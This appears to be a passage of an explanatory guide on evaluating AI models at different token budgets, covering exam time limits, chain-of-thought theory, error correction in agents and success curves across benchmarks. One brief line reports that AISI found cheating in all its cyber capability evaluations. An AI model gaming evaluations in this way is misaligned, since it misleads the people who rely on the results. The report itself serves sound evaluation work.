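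Suppose two students each have an ability one unit above the difficulty of every question on a test, which gives them a 73% chance of answering each one correctly. One takes about 60 seconds per question. The other has a $\tau$ that is 0.69 higher and takes about 30. In 20 minutes, the slower student answers 20 questions and gets about 15 right, while the faster one answers 40 and gets about 29 right. The faster student looks twice as good if the score is the number of correct answers. If the statistician treats unreached questions as missing rather than wrong, the model estimates about the same ability for both students and attributes the difference in scores to speed.

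The model assumes that each person keeps to one speed and one level of ability throughout the test. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* notes that the model tends to suit tests with generous time limits or none, so it is least reliable when time pressure is greatest. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* extends the model to people who switch between faster and slower ways of answering.

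A more basic limitation is that the model measures ability only at the pace a person chose. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* calls the results "effective" ability and speed, because the same person could have worked more slowly and made fewer mistakes. A fast student with a middling $\theta$ might excel with more care, but finding out requires testing that student again at a slower pace.

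### Who gains from extra time

Exam boards give many disabled students extra time, typically 25% in England and 50% or more in the United States. The usual justification, called the interaction hypothesis, is that extra time helps students whose disability slows them down but not other students, who can already show what they know.

Sireci, Scarpati and Li examined this hypothesis in a 2005 review. Extra time tended to help students without disabilities too, but it fairly consistently helped those with disabilities more, and the reviewers proposed revising the hypothesis to allow for this. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual. Most found some benefit, but its size varied so much with the test and the students that the review gave no general figure.

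Whether the limit was holding anyone back can explain much of the variation. Lesaux and colleagues compared timed and untimed reading tests. Without a limit, people with reading disabilities attempted many more questions, while stronger readers attempted only a few more because they had nearly finished within the limit. Lewandowski and colleagues set limits so tight that everyone was short of time even with the extension. In those studies, students without disabilities gained more from the extra time than students with disabilities. Elliott and Marquart extended a maths test from 20 minutes to 40 and found no significant effect in either group, probably because most students had finished within 20.

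Extra time also can't make up for missing knowledge. When Mandinach and colleagues studied the SAT, the American college admission test, middle- and high-attaining students gained somewhat from extra time and low-attaining students hardly at all. But a randomised experiment by the National Board of Medical Examiners, described in the foreword to Margolis and Feinberg's book, found that low scorers gained most. The two results may be compatible, since a weak candidate for a medical licence probably still knows enough medicine to use the extra time.

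People also differ in how they use their time. Wei and Zhang (2023), in *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes*, analysed a US national maths test taken by 13- and 14-year-olds. Compared with pupils with learning disabilities who had no extra time, those who received it and used it scored higher, and those who received it but didn't use it scored lower. The groups were not randomly assigned, so the pupils who used the extra time may have been keener. According to Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025), some pupils rush, some linger over the first questions and then fade, and some work methodically but slowly, with this last group benefiting most from extra time.

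A few studies have even found lower scores with extra time. Students may have gone back, doubted their correct answers and changed them.

### When speed is part of the ability

Gernsbacher, Soicher and Becker-Blease argued in 2020 that time limits make tests less valid, reliable, inclusive and equitable. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* (Weiner, Park and colleagues, including Gernsbacher, 2026) applies the argument to medicine and recommends double time for every candidate. It points out that when teachers give everyone enough time, students who finish late do as well on average as those who finish early.

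This finding doesn't contradict the speed-accuracy trade-off, which describes what happens when one person speeds up. Benjamin Lovett, in another chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's book, accepts the finding but doubts that it settles the matter. It means there are about as many slow, accurate students as fast, accurate ones, and an employer might still prefer the fast ones.

Researchers can test whether extra time distorts scores by checking how well the scores predict later results. Searcy and colleagues followed 76,262 medical students who had taken the American medical school admission test in standard time and 449 who had received extra time. The two groups had almost the same average score, yet 17.9% of the extra-time group failed the first part of the licensing exam at their first attempt, compared with 6% of the standard-time group. In a similar study of law students, those who had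 received extra time on the admission test had first-year grades 0.43 standard deviations lower than those who had not, although the two groups' admission scores were again almost equal.

Weiner and colleagues reply that the medical study did not record who received extra time on the licensing exam. A survey of medical schools looked at students who had extra time or other adjustments at school and applied for them on that exam. More than half were refused, so the exam's time limit may have caused some of those failures. Lovett acknowledges this gap in the data. In the studies, scores earned with extra time predicted less success later on, but the data don't show whether the admission scores were too high or the licensing scores were too low.

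Even Weiner and colleagues would keep time limits for simulated emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. A doctor who makes the right decision ten minutes late has still failed. Their case against time limits is much stronger for written tests of knowledge.

### From exam rooms to models

Ability and speed are separate for models too. If one model needs 3 million tokens for a task and another needs 30 million, both can do it within a budget of 50 million, although the second will cost more. A run that hits its limit before the model submits anything is more like a question a test taker never reached than a wrong answer. An evaluator should record it as unreached, even if it counts as a failure for a user with the same limit.

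The effect of nerves on people is a poorer guide to how models behave. In one experiment that Weiner and colleagues describe, doctors in training made 37% more diagnostic errors when the experimenters led them to believe they were behind schedule, although they had as much time as everyone else. A model doesn't get tired or anxious in the way these doctors might. Its performance can decline over a long run because it loses track of its earlier work, but rest doesn't fix that.

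Students who have sat a paper once remember the questions, so exam designers need two groups or two versions of the test to compare two time limits fairly. An evaluator can give the same model the same task with a budget of 2 million tokens and again with 50 million, and the model starts the second run with no memory of the first. Evaluators can also do the equivalent of the coloured pencils by letting one long run continue and recording whether the model has solved the task as it passes each budget. This uses fewer tokens than separate runs, but knowing the limit can affect how a model works, as it can for Harik's hurried candidates. A model told that it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million quite differently from one told that it has only 2 million.

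## Why extra reasoning changes what a model can do

A larger budget lets a model do more computation in sequence, keep notes, catch mistakes, abandon an approach that isn't working and use tools. Each of these helps on some tasks and hardly at all on others, so a budget that greatly improves results on one test may not improve them on another.

### Computation in sequence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. The top layer produces the next token. One trip through the stack is a forward pass.

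Each layer of a model can do a vast number of calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs an earlier result must happen in a higher layer. Every pass through the model has the same number of layers, however hard the question is. A result from near the top can go back through the lower layers only if the model writes it out as tokens, which become part of the input for later passes. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore give the model a thousand passes, each of which can build on the ones before.

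Suppose five boxes hold five objects, and somebody repeatedly swaps the contents of two boxes. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a task of this kind, in which the model writes out the full contents after each swap:

| Swap | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | key | coin | ring | pen | cup |
| A and B | coin | key | ring | pen | cup |
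| B and C | coin | ring | key | pen | cup |
| A and D | pen | ring | key | coin | cup |
| C and E | pen | ring | cup | coin | key |

Each line is easy because it depends only on the line above and one swap. A model that has to name the contents of box E immediately must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, so that 64 swaps take 6 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed. If the question were only whether the number of swaps is odd or even, their order wouldn't matter and a single pass could count them.

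In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps on a problem of length $n$.

- With no written steps, a transformer can't solve swap puzzles of every length, whatever its training.
- About $\log n$ steps add little.
- About $n$ steps are enough for the swaps, and for imitating any other machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input once.
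- About $n^2$ steps are enough to find out whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two places.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a time that grows in that way.

The limit on transformers without written steps rests on a widely believed conjecture that some step-by-step problems have no highly parallel solution. It also concerns problems of unlimited length, so a real model may solve short ones in a single pass. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, which can spread its attention perfectly evenly over the tokens it selects and rescale its internal numbers more flexibly than usual. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

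*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, as real ones do. Such a transformer can imitate any circuit of $T$ logic gates if it writes $T$ steps. One or two layers are enough for rearrangements of five objects if the model writes its steps, according to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025).

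*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a relative of the swap puzzle, in which a series of rotations leaves an object in one of 60 orientations. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right on sequences of up to 128 rotations. With filler text in place of those steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Filler gives a model more tokens to process in parallel but no intermediate results to build on. Without written steps, a network of 2 layers began to fail after about 8 rotations, one of 4 layers after about 30 and one of 8 layers after about 110.

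Commercial models are much deeper. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated that a pass through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, contains at most 11,662 basic operations in sequence. Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 to that maximum, while each token the model writes allows another full pass.

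A model may be able to use only a small part of this depth on a given problem. He and colleagues also gave the rotation puzzle, in words, to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. Without written steps, it scored at most 3%, even on four rotations. With them, it scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. Written steps were necessary here, but the model still made mistakes in them.

### Written steps as memory

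The lines of the swap table also serve as memory. Once the model has written the last line, it no longer needs the swaps or the earlier lines. The proofs use written steps in the same way. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs typically show a transformer imitating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The written tokens record the machine's state and the tape's contents.

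He and colleagues found signs of the same thing in maths problems. When they shuffled the sentences of a model's finished reasoning and made the model answer immediately, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning. Apparently, some sentence already contained the answer and the model only had to retrieve it.

This helps explain why a model whose budget cuts its reasoning short can report what it has already written but can't do the missing work in its final pass. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, its accuracy was 33%. That first half already stated the answer to 38% of the problems.

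### Computation without words

When a model reasons in writing, it both computes intermediate results and puts them into words. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using the experimental model from the earlier example about glow sticks and jars. Each round of internal computation repeats the middle four of the model's eight layers, so with 32 rounds the model works like a network of 132 layers.

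On multiple-choice tests, the model writes no reasoning, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, its score rose from 23% with 4 rounds to 38% with 32 rounds. Guessing would score 25%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, its score rose from 36% to 65%.

The low scores might simply reflect that 4 rounds is an unusual setting for a model that trained with 32 on average. But the researchers also trained an ordinary version that always used one round, and it scored 46% on the easier ARC questions, compared with 54% for the recurrent model with 32 rounds at the same stage of training. Extra computation can therefore help even when the model doesn't write any of it out.

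*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra round adds a full pass through the repeated layers and, with standard software, needs more memory. A fixed number of rounds is still a fixed depth, so this model would also fail on a long enough list of swaps. An evaluator who limited only its tokens would fail to account for most of its computation.

### Checking and repair

A small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. If each step independently has probability $p$ of being right and any mistake makes the task fail, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

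Now suppose the model catches and fixes a share $c$ of its mistakes. The chance that a step leaves an uncorrected mistake falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-c)$, so the probability of success becomes

$$P = \left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]^n$$

If a model with 99% accuracy per step fixes 90% of its mistakes, its accuracy rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing a 100-step task is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula without self-correction, in which success is per-step accuracy raised to the number of steps, to calculate how long a task can be before success falls to 50%. The limit is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so fixing nine mistakes in ten allows tasks ten times as long. However, checking for mistakes takes tokens, and a tight budget may leave no room for it.

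Reasoning models still show something like this decline. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family on tasks such as adding up long lists of numbers. Success rates fell roughly exponentially as the lists grew. Correct answers also became longer, so a length limit that is generous for short problems may cut off answers to long ones.

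For agents, a repair rate of 90% looks optimistic. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. After a first mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. These figures are for whole runs rather than single mistakes, so they don't measure the repair rate directly, but a repair rate of 30% in the formula would give a success rate of about 50%.

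Mistakes aren't independent either. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. This may be partly because hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout, but Sinha and colleagues showed that earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. They asked models to keep a running total and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they planted, the more often the models got the hundredth turn wrong. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

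Agents are much better at fixing mistakes that produce an error message than mistakes that don't. Most agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, eventually recovered from explicit errors, although one had 468 commands rejected before it got seven right. When no error message prompted them, they tended to lose details and leave out final steps. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents working across several computer applications, high-level mistakes triggered no error message and spread for a median of 17 steps. When the agents later took over their own failing runs without a hint, they noticed a problem only 20% to 38% of the time.

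### Other approaches and tools

Sometimes the plan itself is wrong, and correcting individual steps won't fix it. Suppose an agent has a proof whose main argument looks sound but depends on a lemma (a smaller result) it hasn't verified. It can work on the lemma, recheck the argument or start again with a different idea. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Before Thinking* that a bad choice can keep the agent on a hopeless approach for the rest of the run, or make it throw away a correct answer it already has.

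An agent built at Meta lists its possible next moves and weighs them against the remaining budget before choosing one. On a benchmark that requires agents to reconstruct computer programs, it passed 71.5% of the tests with GPT-5.5 as its model, while a version that chose each move in a single step passed 63.7%. The extra deliberation could make results worse when the budget was small.

Tools can supply information that reasoning alone can't. A search returns a fact the model never learned, and a test run shows whether a program works. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Agents operating computers noticed their mistakes more often, but got less feedback and stayed stuck. Tools can also take over serial computation. A model that can run code can apply a thousand swaps with a short program instead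 of writing out each one.

### How models learned to use more reasoning

Older models could write out steps when asked, but gained little from reasoning at great length. Reinforcement learning changed this by having models attempt many problems with known answers. A program checks the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. Researchers still disagree about how much this training adds new abilities rather than drawing out existing ones.

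The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers in the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model's answers grew longer as its performance improved, and it began revisiting what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait". Rewarding length directly doesn't seem to work as well. When a small model in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) was rewarded for longer answers, it learned to write far more, but its accuracy hardly changed.

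In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration of controlling the length of a model's reasoning from outside. They trained an open model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. To shorten its reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, which made the model answer. To lengthen it, they suppressed that marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three.

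Forcing the model to reason longer, by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The score levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and adding too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

*It's Not That Simple* (Wu, 2025) argues that most of s1's rising curve came from cutting the reasoning short. A low limit lowers a model's score, and raising the limit only restores its usual score. Adding "Wait" to prolong the reasoning gave inconsistent results, and one model went back and forth on whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose best performance rose as it learned to reason for longer. An evaluator who sees a rising success curve should therefore check whether the small budgets cut off reasoning that the model would soon have finished.

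Reasoning training can make a very large difference. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one turn when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both let users set a model's reasoning effort. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. At large budgets, the newer models usually did better, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

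### When the record no longer fits

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested, the smallest window held 200,000 tokens. A run can use many millions of tokens because the count includes text each time the model rereads it, but the run's record will eventually outgrow the window.

Compaction let the model continue past that point. Whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary of the earlier turns, and the scaffold replaced those turns with the summary.

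For the swap puzzle, a perfect summary is one line long, because only the current contents of the boxes matter. But in most work, nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An agent trying to break into a server might see an odd port number in the first hour and need it in the sixth. If the summary left it out, the agent has to find it again. If the summary omits failed attempts, the agent may repeat them, and if it presents a guess as a fact, the agent may no longer have the evidence against that guess.

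One remedy is to store the full record outside the context window. Dahal and colleagues built an agent that works from a short account of its progress and can retrieve earlier work in full, although it must still identify when it needs to. Progress counters also seemed to keep agents in *ASIWorld* on track during long, repetitive jobs, but the agents could overlook side tasks that had no counter.

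Models can also lose track long before the context window is full. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the hundredth turn than on the first, even when the record contained no mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had runs that went off course, and the breakdowns did not coincide with a full window, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

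### Tasks that should gain little

Extra reasoning does little to help a model answer a question that depends on a fact it doesn't know. A person or model that has never learned the date of an obscure treaty usually can't deduce it. Geiping and colleagues tested their model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. With 32 rounds of internal computation, it scored 38%, and it scored 49% when they put a relevant fact before each question. If the task allows a web search, a larger budget may help the model find the missing fact.

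Tasks that give no way to check an answer also tend to gain less from extra reasoning, because the model can't tell which of its answers to keep. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback, and may make it worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 27% of its mistakes. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 17% of its mistakes, possibly because they were deeper.

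Reasoning can help even when the model has no way to check its answer. The swap puzzle gives no feedback, yet writing out the steps lets a model solve long versions of it. But once the model has written the last step, it can only use further tokens to go over the same work.

Some tasks, such as sorting messages by topic or picking a name out of a document, need no written steps. A single pass is often enough, so a larger reasoning budget mostly adds cost.

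Many real tasks depend on both reasoning and information the model may not have. A model diagnosing a patient from written notes may need long reasoning to connect the symptoms. But if the diagnosis depends on a blood test that nobody ordered, reasoning for 50 million tokens instead of 50,000 will hardly help.

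## Setting the budget and reading the success curve

It is hard to tell in advance how much a model will gain from a larger budget on a particular set of tasks. An evaluator can find out by starting with a reasonable limit and raising it for as long as the score keeps improving:

1. Choose a first cap (the token count at which a run has to stop) from the time the tasks take a skilled human.
2. Run the model several times on each task and record how many tokens it had used at each success.
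3. Draw the success curve.
4. Check whether the curve is still rising at the cap.
5. If it is, raise the cap and continue until the curve flattens or the cost reaches the maximum written down before the test.

### Choosing the first cap

AISI compared the time people need to complete tasks with the number of tokens models need. It used 211 of METR's software tasks, with results from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of its own hacking tasks, with results from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. For each task, AISI used the lowest number of tokens any agent had needed to solve it, which leaves out much of the waste in an ordinary run.

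In both sets, the relation was roughly a power law, meaning tokens grow as human time raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. AISI puts the exponent at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task, and billions for a week's work.

The exponent and the round figures don't agree. An hour is 60 minutes, but going from thousands of tokens to millions is a factor of 1,000, which needs an exponent of about 1.7. If a one-minute task costs 5,000 tokens, the different exponents predict these costs:

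| Exponent | One minute | One hour | A 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| 1.7 | 5,000 | 5.3 million | 2.8 billion |

The direction of the fit may be part of the explanation. AISI doesn't say whether it predicted tokens from human time or human time from tokens. If time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, tokens grow as time to the power 1.4. In July 2026, AISI described the detailed work as forthcoming, but its blog listed no follow-up by late November.

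The direction of the fit matters even more when the data are scattered. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared tokens with human solving times on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. For GPT-5.4, the tokens written per correct answer grew as human time to the power 0.644, with an R² of 0.54 (R² is the share of the variation that the fit explains). The exponents from the two directions always multiply to R², so predicting time from tokens would give 0.54/0.644, or about 0.84. That implies tokens grow as time to the power 1/0.84, or about 1.19. Tokens can therefore appear to grow more slowly or faster than human time, depending on the direction of the fit. But reversing AISI's 0.7 gives only 1.4, so the direction probably isn't the whole explanation.

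AISI's results on particular tasks differ in how many tokens models needed per hour of human work. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per human hour, in line with the round figures. But AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six hacking tasks of eight human hours or more on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour, consistent with the middle row of the table.

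A fitted exponent is probably also too low for long tasks. A task appears in the data only if some agent solved it, so long tasks that needed more than the cap are missing. Very short tasks may also flatten the fitted line, because the model has to read its instructions however trivial the task is. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's current suite of 228 tasks includes 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute. Separately, METR averages the human times only over people who succeeded, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is.

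It therefore seems safer to base the first cap on the higher figure and the longest task in the set, because a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. If the longest task takes 8 hours, 1.5 million tokens per hour gives 12 million. That is an estimate for a success that uses unusually few tokens, so a first cap of 50 million would be reasonable. If the program stops each run at its first success, a cap that is too high wastes tokens only on runs that haven't succeeded.

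### Recording each success

The cap should be in tokens, because other limits can hide large differences in computation. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), AI agents prepared entries for a series of game competitions under the same limits on the number of matches. Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million tokens in total, more than five times GPT6-sol's 260 million, yet won three gold medals to GPT6-sol's four. Token use also varied widely between games for the same model: Kimi K3 used 1.5 million tokens on one game and 89 million on another.

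Most tests have several limits at once, and raising one may expose another. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents combine clinical evidence, limited agents to 40 messages. When the researchers gave three agents 80 messages on the 24 items where an agent had hit the limit, they also had to raise the token limit, the time limit and the context window size. They concluded that the original ranking in this part of the test depended on the budget, and declined to present it as a property of the models.

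With the token counts recorded, the evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues define it in this way. Let $s_i$ be 1 if run $i$ ever succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens used when it first succeeds. For $N$ runs, the height of the curve at budget $t$ is

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

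where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the success came within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are five runs with a cap of 20 million. Three succeed, after 0.8 million, 3 million and 12 million tokens, and two never do. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 20 million.

A curve of this kind can never fall, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In a separate analysis of runs where nobody told the model whether it was right, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, a medical test where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. If users will see only the final answer, the evaluator should draw a second curve that counts only the model's latest answer at each budget.

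The evaluator should also read the transcripts of late successes, because some may come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Testing for a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the curve is rising at the cap $C$ by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(C) - y(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Dividing the gain from a doubling by $\log_{10} 2$ (about 0.30) gives the gain per tenfold increase. They treat the curve as flat if $g$ is below 1 percentage point.

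Suppose an evaluator gives a model five runs at each of 100 tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. Of the 500 runs, 300 succeed by 25 million tokens and 310 by 50 million, so the curve rises from 60% to 62%. Then $g$ is 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, and the evaluator should raise the cap. At a new cap of 200 million, 325 runs succeed by 100 million tokens and 326 by the end, a rise of 0.2 points. Now $g$ is about 0.7, so the curve counts as flat.

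Whether the curve counts as flat or rising can depend on a single run. With 500 runs, it counts as flat if there is one success in the second half of the budget and as rising if there are two. With 60 runs (12 tasks, five runs each), a single late success adds 1.7 points and makes $g$ about 5.5, so the curve counts as flat only if there are no late successes.

Having no late successes isn't strong evidence of a plateau either. If an event never happens in $n$ independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 60 runs that is 5%, which would make $g$ about 17. Ruling out a slope of 1 point would take about 1,000 runs with no late successes, and more in practice, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. An evaluator with fewer runs should report the slope with its uncertainty and not claim a plateau.

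A mixture of short and long tasks can also produce a false plateau. Suppose 90 tasks take a person an hour and 10 take 20 hours, and the model needs at least 30 million tokens for each long one. With a cap of 20 million, the model may finish all the short tasks it can do by 8 million, and the curve will be flat from there to the cap. Separate curves for short and long tasks would reveal this, since the curve for the long ones would still be at zero. In the tests AISI ran with Irregular, about 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and the model solved them only when the cap rose to 50 million.

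A simpler test works for short questions. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looks for the smallest budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays at or above that level at every larger budget. On two sets of routine maths problems, 256 tokens of reasoning was enough, but this was the smallest budget tested, so the true figure may be lower. On AIME competition problems, no budget met the criterion, because in some runs the model never settled on an answer and accuracy never stabilised. The test needs a score from runs that end on their own, which are usually too expensive for long agent tasks.

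METR (2026) argues that a score at one level of spending is unsatisfactory if the curve doesn't flatten at any affordable budget, and suggests reporting how much more the model achieves for each increase in spending. On many tests, each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, while on others it multiplies the score by about the same factor. The first pattern is a straight line when only the budget axis is logarithmic, and the second when both axes are. Neither pattern can continue forever if the score is the share of tasks solved, because that share can't exceed 100%.

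### Results from seven benchmarks

The study by McFadyen and colleagues is the broadest application of this method so far. Their main experiment tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, where the model works by typing commands into a terminal
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems
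- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many academic fields
- the hard part of HealthBench, where the model responds to medical conversations and a second model grades it against criteria written by doctors.

All the models used the same simple scaffold at a high reasoning setting and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model ran each task ten times, five with correctness feedback and five without, for 23,880 runs in all. The feedback showed whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A second model ended a run if at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

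The researchers then compared scores at their own caps with scores at the budgets that published tests usually allow. Where published budgets covered a range, the researchers used the top of it. The last column below shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap tested (tokens) | Average gain and spread (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
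|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and in the plateau test all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

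The spreads for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the gains, so the averages are poor predictors of any one model's gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between the usual budget and the cap. SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern.

The study also includes earlier AISI data on two hacking tests, which covered a partly different group of models and always gave feedback. On a set of 71 separate tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving at the cap. On The Last Ones, with caps of up to 100 million, three of five models were still improving. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which was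 already completing most of the attack. When a curve flattens near the top of the scale, as Mythos Preview's did, evaluators need harder tasks.

In its July post, AISI says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points because it starts from 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the improvement has occurred.

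AISI's percentages are probably also relative gains, not percentage points. It gives a gain of about 22% for maths and academic tasks, but scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam each rose by less than 12 points on average over budget ranges at least as wide. On TerminalBench, the average model solved 66% of tasks in a single run at the cap. A relative gain of 25% would mean it solved about 53% at 1 million tokens, a rise of 13 points. This fits reasonably well with the slope of 9 points per tenfold increase near the cap, where the curve was already bending.

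The curves may be flat partly because of the test procedure. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself, so the 10-million-token cap never ended a run. Repetition also ended 98% of runs without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath, but on TerminalBench about a third used up their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the flat HealthBench curve, including missing medical knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold and a grader that can't detect further improvement.

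The FrontierMath result needs particular caution. With only 12 tasks, a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two extra problems per run. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. All the results come from one scaffold, which the researchers deliberately kept simple, so they describe the gains as a conservative lower bound. The next section covers how much of the benefit came from resubmitting answers or from making several separate runs.

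### Reach, reliability and efficiency

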